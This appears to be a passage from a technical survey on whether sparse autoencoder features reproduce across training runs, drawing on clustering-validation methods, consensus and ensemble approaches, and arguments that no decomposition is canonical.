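
### Prediction strength

Tibshirani and Walther (2005), in *Cluster Validation by Prediction Strength*, split the data into a training half and a test half and cluster each into K clusters. They then assign every test point to the nearest training centre. For each test cluster, they compute the proportion of its pairs of points that were assigned to the same training centre. The prediction strength is the lowest of these proportions, averaged over several random splits of the data.

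If a test cluster has ten points and the training centres put eight of them in one cluster and two in another, 29 of its 45 pairs (0.64) stay together. Tibshirani and Walther choose the largest K with a prediction strength above a threshold of 0.8 to 0.9, so this cluster alone would rule out its K.

They take the minimum because an average can hide a bad cluster. Suppose the data have 20 real clusters and the analyst asks for 21. One cluster gets split arbitrarily, but the other 19 come out the same every time, so the average similarity is still about 0.95. They criticize the method of Ben-Hur and colleagues for this, among other reasons. The criticism applies more strongly to a dictionary, where an average may cover 16,000 features.

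They also tried the method on gene activity in samples from 85 breast cancer patients, where an earlier analysis had reported at least four classes. Prediction strength was 0.53 for two clusters and 0.34 for four. The main division of the earlier kind of tree reached only 0.59 when they checked it with k-means.

Tibshirani and Walther say that prediction strength measures only part of the error. It estimates how much a clustering varies between samples, but they found no good way to estimate the error from merging distinct groups.

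### Scoring one cluster at a time

Christian Hennig's 2007 method scores each cluster separately. The analyst clusters the full data, then resamples the data many times and clusters each resample. For each original cluster, the analyst finds the most similar cluster in each resample, using the Jaccard coefficient to measure similarity. This is the number of points the two clusters share divided by the number in at least one of them. If 50 members of the original cluster are in the resample, and the best match contains 45 of them plus 5 other points, the coefficient is 45/55, or 0.82. The cluster's score is its average coefficient over all resamples. By the usual rule of thumb, a cluster is stable if its average is 0.75 or more, and it has dissolved in a particular resample if its coefficient there is 0.5 or less.

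This method suits data in which some clusters are real and the rest are made of leftover points that the algorithm had to put somewhere. It is also the closest of these methods to what interpretability researchers do, since they too want to know which parts of a decomposition to trust.

### Matching the features of two dictionaries

The adjusted Rand index doesn't apply directly to dictionaries. If each input activates fifty features, two inputs may share twenty, so whether they are "together" has no yes-or-no answer. SAE researchers instead compute cosines between the feature directions of SAEs trained with different seeds, as Lim and colleagues do. They then pair up the features and count the pairs whose cosine is above a threshold, often 0.7.

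The simplest way to pair the features of two dictionaries is to match each feature to its nearest counterpart, but then several features can share the same one. Suppose the first dictionary has directions at 0° and 60° in a plane, and the second has directions at 30° and 100°. The 30° direction is nearest to both directions in the first dictionary, with a cosine of 0.87 to each, and the 100° direction is left unmatched. One-to-one matching instead chooses the pairs that maximize the total cosine. It pairs 0° with 30° and 60° with 100°, and the second pair has a cosine of only 0.77. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best one-to-one matching efficiently, even for tens of thousands of features.

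Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared the two approaches and found that both matched almost the same share of features. They prefer one-to-one matching in principle. Besides its decoder direction, each feature has an encoder direction, which determines how strongly an input activates it, so they also match the encoder directions separately. They count a feature as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7.

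### How many features two runs share

By this definition, two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on one layer of Pythia-160M, shared only 42% of their features, although they were trained on the same data in the same order. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. The cosine similarities fell into two groups, one of close matches and one of poor ones, so the result doesn't depend much on the exact threshold.

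Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer with different seeds, and about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. This share fell only slowly as they added runs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

Wider dictionaries overlapped less, and so did those with more active features per input, which agrees with the drop that Lim and colleagues saw. Longer training increased the overlap. SAEs with an L1 penalty, the sum of absolute coefficients, shared more features than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. Earlier researchers reported that more than 90% of features were shared on GPT-2, but they used smaller SAEs with an L1 penalty.

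Features that recurred in more runs also tended to have better automated interpretability scores, which measure how well a language model's description of a feature predicts where the feature is active. But some features without a match scored well. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1. Its average cosine similarity with its assigned partner in the other SAE was only 0.10.

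Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up activations in a useful way but does not give a complete list of the features the model really uses.

### The case for a standard consistency score

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, are more optimistic. They propose a score called PW-MCC, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient:

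PW-MCC = (1/h) Σᵢ |cos(dᵢ, d′ᵢ)|

Here h is the width, dᵢ is a direction in the first dictionary, and d′ᵢ is its partner under the best one-to-one matching. Two identical dictionaries score 1 whatever the order of their features. Because of the absolute value, opposite directions also count as a match. That makes sense for dictionaries in general, but most SAEs don't allow negative coefficients, so opposite directions in them are different features.

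On Pythia-160M, TopK SAEs with 16,384 features reached a PW-MCC of about 0.80. Agreement was lowest for rare features. Those active on at most 2.4 of every million tokens had an average cosine of 0.51 with their partners, compared with 0.96 for the most common features. Pairs with similar directions also had similar descriptions. A language model rated their similarity at 8.3 out of 10 for pairs with a cosine above 0.58, and at 1.7 for the worst-matched pairs.

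Song and colleagues want researchers to report PW-MCC alongside reconstruction and sparsity. PW-MCC falls when L0 is too high or too low, so it can help researchers choose L0, which reconstruction error can't do. Researchers who share an SAE, or who change a model's behaviour through one of its features, also rely on that feature being more than an accident of one run. Measuring PW-MCC takes at least one extra training run, and two or three runs are usually enough for a steady average. For a one-off analysis, Song and colleagues accept that the money may be better spent on longer training, but they want researchers to list the missing check as a limitation.

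Proponents of this view also give a theoretical reason to expect repeated fits to agree. A code is k-sparse if at most k of its coefficients are nonzero. A dictionary meets the spark condition at k if two different k-sparse codes never produce the same activation vector. For the coloured shapes, the attribute dictionary meets this condition at k = 2, but the combination dictionary doesn't, because "red square" plus "blue round" gives the same vector as "red round" plus "blue square".

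Song and colleagues adapt a theorem by Hillar and Sommer to show that if two dictionaries meet the condition and both reconstruct a sufficiently varied set of data exactly with k-sparse codes, they must be the same apart from the order and scale of their directions. They prove that a TopK SAE meets the condition if its encoder can recover every k-sparse code from the decoder's output for that code.

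The data must be varied. The coloured shapes contain only four combinations, so the attribute dictionary and the version shifted by v both fit them, even though both meet the condition at k = 2. The theorem requires a far more varied set of k·C(h, k)² codes, where C(h, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of h. With 16,384 features and k = 2, that is about 3.6 × 10¹⁶ codes.

Fewer data points can be enough in practice. In a synthetic test with 16 ground-truth features and three active at a time, the formula gives 940,800 data points. TopK SAEs trained on 50,000 points matched the true directions with an average cosine of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty. Nobody can check whether real activations are varied enough, so Song and colleagues treat a high score on them as evidence of approximate consistency, not as a guarantee.

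Their other synthetic tests show that good dictionaries can differ between runs. With 160 learned features for 80 true ones, the similarity to the true features was 0.95, but the similarity between runs was only 0.77. Several learned features matched the same true feature about equally well, and different runs ended up with different ones.

### Changing the seed or changing the data

The clustering methods, such as that of Ben-Hur and colleagues, change the data between runs, while these SAE experiments keep it fixed. Paulo and Belrose change only the starting weights, and Song and colleagues vary only the randomness of training. Their tests are closer to restarting k-means from different centres, and they mainly show how many different solutions training can reach on one dataset. A feature could recur with every seed and still depend on a quirk of the text in that dataset, as the two clusters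 of mice depended on one batch.

Von Luxburg warns that too large a change can destroy the structure the analyst is looking for, while too small a change makes everything look stable. Paulo and Belrose mention a likely case of too small a change. Other researchers had matched features between neighbouring layers using the Gemma Scope SAEs, but those SAEs all started from the same seed, so some of the agreement probably came from their shared starting weights.

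Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on random selections of 5, 25 and 50 million activation vectors and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million, using the same definition of a shared feature as Paulo and Belrose. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that matched the reference rose from 2% at 5 million to 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million.

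Reconstruction quality stabilized much earlier. Ghosh and colleagues measured how much of its predictive ability the model keeps when the reconstruction replaces the real activations, with 1 meaning all of it. The SAEs trained on 5 million vectors scored, on average, only 0.007 below the reference. Two dictionaries can therefore reconstruct about equally well while having few features in common.

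Many features had a recognisable counterpart before they matched it closely. Even at 5 million, the encoder and decoder matchings gave the same partner for 67% of features, although the average decoder cosine was only 0.45.

These percentages don't measure how many features two full-size runs would share, since each small run was compared only with the reference. The runs may also have had the same starting weights, which would make the agreement higher than it would be with new seeds. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print as examples, the feature has the same number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights had been different.

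The effect of more data is also hard to separate from the effect of longer training. Ghosh and colleagues describe the number of training steps as fixed, but they also say that each selected vector was used once. With their batch size of 2,048, using each vector once would give the smallest run about 2,400 steps and the reference about 244,000. Since Paulo and Belrose found that longer training increases overlap, some of the rise from 2% to 29% may have come from the extra steps.

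### Why rankings of SAE types disagree

Paulo and Belrose found more agreement with an L1 penalty than with TopK, while Song and colleagues found the reverse. One possible reason is that Song and colleagues tuned each type of SAE for the highest PW-MCC before comparing them. Another is that their score averages over the whole dictionary, and their L1 SAEs had many rare, inconsistent features that pulled the average down.

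The threshold can matter as well. In the experiments by Ghosh and colleagues on another language model, Qwen3-8B, the share of features that matched the reference at 50 million vectors was:

| Minimum cosine | ReLU SAE with L1 penalty | BatchTopK SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 61.7% | 72.8% |
| 0.5 | 41.4% | 49.5% |
| 0.7 | 29.5% | 18.2% |

The ReLU SAE had more very close matches, and the BatchTopK SAE had more moderate ones. A count of pairs above 0.7 therefore favours the ReLU SAE, while an average over all pairs also reflects the BatchTopK SAE's moderate matches. This doesn't explain every case, since the ReLU SAE was ahead at all three thresholds on Pythia-160M. Still, a claim about which type is more consistent needs to specify the measure, and 0.80 on one measure doesn't contradict 42% on another.

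### When two features count as the same

Two features can have similar directions and still be active on different inputs. Lim and colleagues checked for this and found that matched features were usually active on the same text. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) uses a stricter test by checking whether removing either feature has the same effect on the model.

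Li trained SAEs on the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP, five with different seeds in each of three settings. The seed determined the starting weights and the order of the training data. Li matched the features one to one by their decoder directions. To remove a feature, Li subtracted its contribution from the activations at one layer, ran the rest of the model, and recorded how the output changed. Li then did the same with the matched feature from another SAE. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

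| Setting | Features per SAE | Average L0 | Pairs that pass, of 2,560 | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 304 (12%) | 512 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 1,057 (41%) | 1,338 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 1,790 (70%) | 2,016 |

No pair passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions, or when Li shuffled the matches between trained SAEs. Every pair that passed had both cosines above 0.7. But many pairs above 0.7 failed, including 208 of the 512 in layer 6 of DINOv2, so the usual threshold is too lenient by this standard.

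A formula from the same paper shows why. Before the rest of the model runs, the squared difference between two features' contributions, relative to the size of the first, is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine between the decoder directions, ρ measures how well the two features' activations agree across inputs, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. The value is 0 only if all three equal 1. Even with the most favourable r, it can't fall below 1 − (cρ)², so it stays above a quarter unless cρ is at least 0.87. Two features with a decoder cosine of 0.7 would miss that mark even if they were active on exactly the same inputs.

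This calculation takes less compute than the full test and predicted its result well, with 23 to 34 errors per 2,560 pairs, compared with 57 to 86 for a rule based on the encoder and decoder cosines. Neither can replace the full test entirely. In one pair, the contributions were similar at the layer, differing by 0.18, but the rest of the model amplified the difference to 0.45. The amplification recurred on a new set of images.

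A feature that fails might have been split into several features in the other SAE. Li tested this by replacing the match with up to eight features chosen to reproduce the original contribution, and then with a weighted sum of all the other SAE's features. Neither helped much. With the weighted sum, at most 11 of the failing pairs with a cosine of 0.7 or lower passed in each setting.

The share of pairs that pass may differ considerably for language models. Li's SAEs in the DINOv2 settings were trained on only about a million distinct activation vectors, repeated about 80 times, and the layer 6 SAEs had far more active features per input than is usual for language models. If agreement depends on data and L0, as the other experiments suggest, the limited data and high L0 would both lower it.

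## The view that many runs should be combined into one dictionary

When two runs disagree, an analyst can distrust both or combine them in the hope that their errors cancel. Statisticians have combined clusterings for more than two decades, and SAE researchers have recently begun to combine dictionaries.

### Consensus clustering

Strehl and Ghosh (2002), in *Cluster Ensembles*, encountered the problem while working for a retailer. The company had several groupings of its customers, based on criteria such as region, credit rating and buying habits, and wanted to merge them into one. The group labels couldn't be averaged, because their numbering is arbitrary. One of Strehl and Ghosh's solutions is to count how often each pair of customers falls in the same group, an approach based on pairs like that of the Rand index.

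Monti, Tamayo and colleagues (2003), in *Consensus Clustering*, apply the same idea to repeated runs on one dataset:

1. Fix a number of clusters, K.
2. Draw a random subsample containing 80% of the points, and cluster it into K clusters. Repeat this 500 times.
3. For each pair of points, divide the number of runs that put them in the same cluster by the number of runs that included both. These fractions form the consensus matrix.
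4. Treat the fractions as similarities and cluster the points again. Monti and colleagues use hierarchical clustering, which keeps merging the two most similar groups until K are left.

Strehl and Ghosh give a small example with seven objects, here called A to G. Two runs find the groups ABC, DE and FG. A third finds AB, CD and EFG. A fourth includes only four of the objects and finds AD and BE. A and B are together in three of the four runs that include both, so their entry is 0.75. A and C are together in two of three, which gives 0.67. The whole matrix is:

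| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.75 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.25 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| G | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |

Hierarchical clustering first merges F with G, then A with B. C joins A and B at an average similarity of 0.67, and D joins E at 0.5. This leaves three groups: ABC, DE and FG. Strehl and Ghosh checked all 301 ways of dividing seven objects into three groups and found that this division shares the most information with the four original clusterings.

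The average entry within each group also shows how far to trust that group. It is 1 for FG, 0.69 for ABC and 0.5 for DE. If every run agreed, the matrix would contain only zeros and ones, so Monti and colleagues choose K partly by how close the entries are to zero or one.

Consensus clustering often does better than a single run, according to *Fast and interpretable consensus clustering via minipatch learning*, but repeating the clustering is very slow on large datasets.

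### Grouping parts instead of points

Like the adjusted Rand index, the consensus matrix doesn't suit dictionaries, because their groups overlap. It would also be enormous, with 10¹⁸ entries for the billion activation vectors that researchers may use to train one SAE.

Biologists ran into the first difficulty with non-negative matrix factorisation, which writes each sample as a sum of parts, with no negative numbers in the parts or their coefficients. An early consensus method assigned each sample to its strongest part, which turned the result back into a clustering, and then built the usual matrix of sample pairs. On the coloured shapes, this method would have to assign a red square to either "red" or "square", although the item contains both equally. Later methods instead pool the parts from all runs, drop any part that has no close neighbours in the pool, and cluster the rest. They take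 the median of each cluster as a consensus part, then refit the coefficients with those parts fixed.

*ICASSO*, by Himberg and Hyvärinen, had already done something similar for independent component analysis, which explains recorded signals as mixtures of statistically independent sources. It runs the analysis many times with different starting values or resampled data, and treats every component from every run as a point. The similarity of two components is the absolute value of their correlation. A reliable component shows up as a tight cluster, because nearly every run finds a version of it. *ICASSO* ranks clusters by the average similarity within the cluster minus the average similarity to components outside it. This score applies the old standard of compact and isolated clusters to components instead of data.

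The method was tested on two minutes of magnetic recordings from a person's brain, with 15 runs and 20 clusters. The two most reliable clusters came from eye movements and the third from the heartbeat. Clusters from biting muscles and a digital watch also ranked in the top seven. The fourth cluster was just as reproducible as those ranked near it, but nobody knew what it was.

Grouping the components brings back the problem of choosing the number of clusters. Three internal indices gave estimates of 9, 12 and 21 clusters for the same pool, so Himberg and Hyvärinen leave the choice to the user.

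### Bagging and boosting SAEs

Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, combine SAEs in two ways. In naive bagging, they train several SAEs that differ only in their starting weights and average the reconstructions. In boosting, they train the SAEs one after another, each to reconstruct what the earlier ones missed, and add the reconstructions.

Both methods in effect concatenate the dictionaries. For the coloured shapes, bagging the attribute dictionary with the combination dictionary gives eight features, and reconstructs a red square as half of "red" plus half of "square" plus half of "red square", with an L0 of three. The two runs learned different features, and the combined dictionary keeps both sets. Boosting would stop after the first SAE here, because a perfect reconstruction leaves no error for a second one to learn.

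Gadgil and colleagues compared ensembles of eight SAEs with a single SAE and with an expanded SAE that had as many features as the whole ensemble. The results for one layer of Gemma-2-2B were:

| | Explained variance | Stability | Training time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single SAE | 0.920 | 0.581 | 11 hours |
| Expanded SAE | 0.948 | 0.268 | 60 hours |
| Naive bagging | 0.974 | 0.633 | 89 hours |
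| Boosting | 0.995 | 0.583 | 125 hours |

On two smaller models, boosting again reconstructed best, but naive bagging did worse than the expanded SAE. Bagging can train its SAEs on eight GPUs at once, while boosting has to train them in sequence.

Bagging improves reconstruction by reducing variance. The expected error of a run is the error of the average reconstruction plus a variance term for how much runs differ, and averaging J independent runs divides that variance by J. This reduction in error does not show whether the features are right. Gadgil and colleagues acknowledge that a theory linking reconstruction to identifiable features would be more useful for interpretability.

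The gain in stability is less convincing. The measure averages each feature's highest cosine similarity with any feature in four other runs. Bagging leaves each SAE's features unchanged, but each of the other runs is now an ensemble with eight times as many features to match against. The rise from 0.581 to 0.633 therefore almost certainly comes from the extra features. The comparison with the expanded SAE avoids this problem because the expanded SAE has as many features as the ensemble. But it was also wider and less sparse than the individual SAEs, and Paulo and Belrose found that both changes reduce overlap between runs.

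Bagging also produces near-copies of the same feature, which can be harmful. In one test, Gadgil and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which the professors were men and the nurses were women. They removed the 20 features most associated with gender and measured how much of the bias disappeared, where 1 means all of it. On Pythia-70M, the score was 0.039 with a single SAE, 0.066 with boosting and 0.021 with bagging. All three scores are low, but bagging probably did worst because removing 20 features left other copies in place. On a related test of whether removing features affects one concept without affecting others, bagging lowered the score from 0.264 to 0.016 on Pythia-160M and from 0.096 to 0.016 on Gemma.

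Boosting avoids most of the duplicate features, but it isn't a consensus method, because each SAE learns to reconstruct what the earlier ones missed. The later SAEs tend to learn narrower features. In one boosted ensemble, a feature in the first SAE was active on programming terms in general, while a feature in the last SAE was active on particular terms such as "syntax error" and "Java". When Gadgil and colleagues used only the best feature to detect a concept, bagging usually did better than boosting. When they used the best two, boosting did better on all four tasks they tried with Pythia-70M.

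### Pooling the features that recur

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, use a method closer to those for independent components. They took up to 96 TopK SAEs of width 16,384, trained on the same layer of GPT-2 with different starting weights. They went through the SAEs in order and added a feature to a pool only if its cosine similarity with every feature already there was below 0.7. For each feature in the pool, they then estimated how often a run finds a match for it.

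From this pool they built new SAEs of the original width, using the features that recurred most, those that recurred least, or a random selection. They tuned each new SAE on about 2 million tokens, whereas the original SAEs were trained on a billion. The SAE built from the most recurrent features reached nearly the same explained variance as an ordinary one. The SAE built from the least recurrent features did worse than one that started from random weights and had the same brief training.

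Comparing against the random selection shows how much of the success comes from choosing recurrent features. Gerasimov and colleagues describe the random selection's performance inconsistently, once as between the other two and once as about equal to the best. If it was about equal, a varied pool without near-copies may be enough for good reconstruction, and choosing recurrent features may mainly improve reproducibility.

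On other tests, the SAE with the most recurrent features was about as good as a standard one. Its average automated interpretability score was 0.850, compared with 0.818 for the standard SAE, and its accuracy in detecting concepts with a single feature was 0.673, compared with 0.656. It was slightly worse on the two tests that involve removing features.

Tuning partly reversed the selection. In one run, every selected feature had a recurrence rate of at least about 0.3 before tuning, but some fell below that afterwards. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that less reproducible directions can help reconstruction. They also note that their result depends on having several trained SAEs to draw from, so it doesn't show that a single training run could be equally stable without a tradeoff.

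The threshold for removing near-copies can hide real disagreement between runs. An equal blend of two perpendicular features has a cosine of 0.707 with each, just above the threshold of 0.7. Suppose some runs on the coloured shapes return the attributes, such as "red", and others return the combinations, such as "red square". "Red square" then counts as a copy of "red", so the pool contains only the attributes if a run with attributes comes first, and only the combinations otherwise. Either way, every feature in the pool appears to recur in every run.

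### What to keep

Consensus clustering assigns every point to one of K clusters, however much the runs disagree, and more runs only make the entries of the consensus matrix more precise. A pool of features, by contrast, grows with every run that finds something new, so the analyst must either accept a larger dictionary or leave some features out.

The loss mainly affects rare features, which Song and colleagues found to be the least consistent between runs. Suppose each run has a 10% chance of finding a certain real but rare feature. The chance that at least one of ten runs finds it is 65%. If the analyst keeps only features that appear in at least five of the ten runs, the chance of keeping it is about 0.2%. Such a rule could discard features like the one for abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations, which Paulo and Belrose found in one SAE without a close match in another.

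Keeping every feature preserves real ones that appear in only one run, but it also preserves every accident of a single run, and an analyst can't tell the two apart by counting recurrences. It also makes the dictionary much larger. Combining eight of the Gemma SAEs, with about 16,000 features each, gives a dictionary of 129,000. Gerasimov and colleagues compromise by fixing the dictionary's size and adding the features that recur most often first, so the cut-off depends on how many features the analyst is willing to have.

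### Stable groups in data without any

Consensus clustering can also produce convincing groups where none exist. For example, about 300 simulated samples spread evenly over a disc have no clusters, but when k-means divides each of 250 subsamples into two, three or four clusters, the consensus matrix shows clear blocks. With seven or eight clusters, the blocks are even clearer. Samples spread evenly over a square give four especially clear blocks, probably because the corners lead k-means to the same division every time.

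The Cancer Genome Atlas, an American research programme, reported four subtypes of the brain cancer glioblastoma, and the consensus matrix for its 202 samples has four crisp blocks. But samples simulated from a single bell-shaped distribution, with the same correlations between genes as the real data, produce equally crisp blocks, so the consensus matrix alone is not evidence for the subtypes. They may still be real, because the real samples showed more structure than the simulated ones on the silhouette and one other measure.

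Monti and colleagues had tested their method on uniformly random data and seen no blocks. They used hierarchical clustering, which tends to put nearly all such points into one cluster and leave a few on their own, whereas k-means splits them into several sizeable clusters. The risk of false groups therefore depends on the algorithm as well as the data.

One remedy is to run the same procedure on simulated data that have the same correlations but no clusters, and check whether the real data give a more stable result. R-universe's *M3C* describes a version of Monti's method with simulated reference data built in. Another remedy is to choose the K with the fewest ambiguous pairs, which are pairs whose entries in the matrix are close to neither 0 nor 1. In the seven-object example, 9 of the 21 pairs have entries between 0.1 and 0.9. This count still has to be compared with counts from simulated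 data, since data without clusters can have few ambiguous pairs too.

Hyvärinen's *ISCTEST* already tests independent components against chance. It clusters components from several people or recording sessions and identifies those that are more consistent than chance would explain. *Testing independent component patterns by inter-subject or inter-session consistency* (Hyvärinen and Ramkumar, 2013) extended the underlying theory from the mixing coefficients to the components and added a new correction for testing many components at once.

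Neither Gadgil and colleagues nor Gerasimov and colleagues report such a test for a combined dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights and found that few features recurred, but they didn't build a pool from them. Good reconstruction can't replace this test, because averaging reduces the variance between runs on any data. A bagged ensemble should therefore reconstruct even structureless activations better than its individual SAEs do on average.

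## The view that no decomposition is the right one and purpose decides

Combining many runs makes sense if they all approximate the same correct decomposition, but some statisticians doubt that a dataset has a single correct clustering. Von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon (2012), in *Clustering*, asked whether a general procedure could compare the quality of clustering algorithms. They concluded that the main obstacle is that nobody can judge a clustering without knowing why the user wanted it and what they will do with it. They recommended different tests for different uses, and a taxonomy of clustering problems so that similar uses can share a test.

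Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, distinguishes realist from constructive aims in clustering. A realist wants to discover groups that exist regardless of the analysis, such as biological species. When the aim is constructive, the analyst wants a convenient division, such as market segments, whether or not there are gaps between the groups. Even a realist has to choose how to define the groups. Marx defined social classes by who owns the means of production, but others define them by occupation, education or wealth, and each definition requires different data and gives different groups.

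Hennig lists 13 properties that someone might want from clusters. These include the compactness that the silhouette rewards and the stability that resampling measures, both of which can conflict with other properties on the list. A connected, dense region may be long and thin, with some points far apart. Stability is often easier to achieve with a few large clusters than with many uniform ones. If a website will show one picture to represent each group of images, the groups need good centres. K-means is a poor way to find species because it penalises large distances within a cluster, and a species can vary widely in size and range.

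Hennig doesn't think this makes clustering arbitrary. Once an analyst has stated the aim, the data can show that some clusterings serve it badly. He thinks clustering becomes scientific when researchers are open about what they require, even if there is no unique answer.

### Kleinberg's theorem

Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, gave a mathematical reason why a general theory is hard to find. He considered functions that take the distances between points and return a partition, and proposed three conditions:

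- Scale invariance: multiplying all distances by the same positive number doesn't change the partition.
- Richness: for every possible partition, some set of distances makes the function return it.
- Consistency: if distances within the returned clusters shrink or stay the same, and distances between them grow or stay the same, the function still returns the same partition.

No function meets all three if there are at least two points. By richness, some set of distances makes the function put every point in its own cluster. All distances are then between clusters, so by consistency the function gives the same answer for any distances that are at least as large. Any set of distances can be made that large by multiplying it by a big enough number, and by scale invariance this doesn't change the answer. The function therefore puts every point in its own cluster whatever the distances are, which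 contradicts richness. A longer version of the argument shows that a function with scale invariance and consistency can never return a partition for one set of distances and a finer version of that partition for another.

Ackerman and Ben-David, in *Measures of Clustering Quality*, blame the consistency condition. Suppose six tight, evenly spaced groups move further apart, but unevenly, so that they form three pairs. The six clusters are no worse than before, but three clusters may now be better, and consistency doesn't let the clustering function switch to them.

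They therefore apply the three conditions to measures of clustering quality instead, and the silhouette meets all three in this form. A clustering's score must not get worse after such a change, but another clustering's score may improve more and overtake it.

The reply shows that the conditions are compatible, but it doesn't single out one measure. Ackerman and Ben-David also propose the weakest link, which measures how easily points in the same cluster can be connected by stepping through other points in that cluster. It divides the longest step needed to connect any two points in the same cluster by the shortest distance between clusters, so lower values are better.

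For example, take two parallel rows of 100 points, with neighbours in a row 1 unit apart and the rows 3 units apart. If each row is a cluster, the weakest link is 1/3 and the average silhouette is about 0. If the clusters are instead the left and right halves of the two rows, the weakest link is 3 and the average silhouette is about 0.6. The rows score better on the weakest link, where lower is better, and the halves score better on the silhouette, although both measures satisfy the conditions. An analyst tracing two roads on a map would want the rows, whereas one placing two warehouses would want the halves.

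### Features that split and combine

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) make a similar case about SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature can be broken down further). Some researchers had hoped that a wide enough SAE would find such a set. The differences between seeds are already evidence against uniqueness, and Leask and colleagues tested the other two properties by comparing SAEs of different widths.

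As a dictionary gets wider, several more specific features often replace one broad feature. This is called feature splitting. In an early example, a feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. If this were the only change, a wide dictionary would be a more detailed version of a narrow one.

Leask and colleagues used eight SAEs with widths from 768 to 98,304, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small. They took features from a wider SAE, added them one at a time to a narrower one and measured the reconstruction error. If the error fell, the feature carried information that the narrower SAE lacked. If it rose, the narrower SAE already had that information, and the reconstruction now included it twice. Features whose cosine similarity with every feature in the narrower SAE was below 0.7 mostly reduced the error.

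Narrow dictionaries are incomplete. Of the 1,536 features in the second-narrowest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the narrowest. One of them was active on the phrase "make sure". The narrowest SAE's squared error rose from 2.70 on inputs where this feature was inactive to 3.29 where it was active. The second-narrowest SAE's error rose about half as much, from 2.23 to 2.52.

Some features in the wider SAEs resembled several narrow-SAE features, as if they were combinations of them. Leask and colleagues attribute this to the sparsity penalty. As with the red squares and blue rounds, one combined feature can replace two simpler ones, which lowers the penalty because fewer features are active.

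They then trained another SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 feature directions of a wide SAE instead of on activations. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four to reconstruct each direction. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. In a test on 1,000 directions, a language model was given descriptions of a direction's parts and had to pick the original feature's description out of five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

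The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the directions are not just sums of the simpler parts. Writing a direction as such a sum also doesn't show that the language model treats Einstein as a combination. Still, the results make it hard to defend any one width as correct. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise researchers to try several widths and choose the one that suits their task.

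### Why some dictionaries are still worse

Even if we accept several levels of detail, some dictionaries are better than others. For the coloured shapes, the combination dictionary is convenient for counting red squares, and the attribute dictionary is convenient for removing colour while keeping shape. It is hard to think of a use for which the version shifted by v would be best.

The two natural dictionaries aren't interchangeable either, because an analyst can build the combinations from the attributes but not the reverse. Adding "red" to "square" gives "red square", but no weighted sum of the four combinations gives "red" alone, because each contains as much shape as colour.

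Real SAEs have a defect, called feature absorption, that doesn't correspond to any level of detail. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with features for both should activate both on text about pigs. But it can use one fewer active feature by adding the mammal direction to "pig" and leaving "mammal" inactive on that text. The "mammal" feature then means "mammal except pig", which is a strange concept for almost any purpose. Similarly, a feature for words starting with S might miss 5% of them for no visible reason.

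*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) ran eight tests, including one for absorption, on more than 200 SAEs of seven types. As width rose from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, reconstruction and automated interpretability scores generally improved, but absorption got clearly worse for six of the seven types. The exception was the Matryoshka SAE, which learns a series of nested dictionaries. Its first features must reconstruct the activations without the later ones, which encourages them to stay general. Width therefore changes more than the level of detail, and an analyst who picks a wide dictionary for its fine distinctions may also get general features that miss cases they should cover.

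### Comparing dictionaries by what they can do

Several of the other tests in *SAEBench* are tasks, including sparse probing with a single feature. Another test replaces some feature values for Paris with those for Tokyo, then checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The benchmark also includes the two removal tests that Gadgil and colleagues used on their ensembles, and a test of whether suppressing features makes a model worse at biology questions but not at others.

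On Gemma-2-2B, at the widest setting and an L0 between 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight tests, even though TopK and BatchTopK SAEs reconstructed the activations better. Two of those five are removal tests, which *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found unreliable. Matryoshka SAEs also showed no advantage at removing bias on the smaller Pythia-160M.

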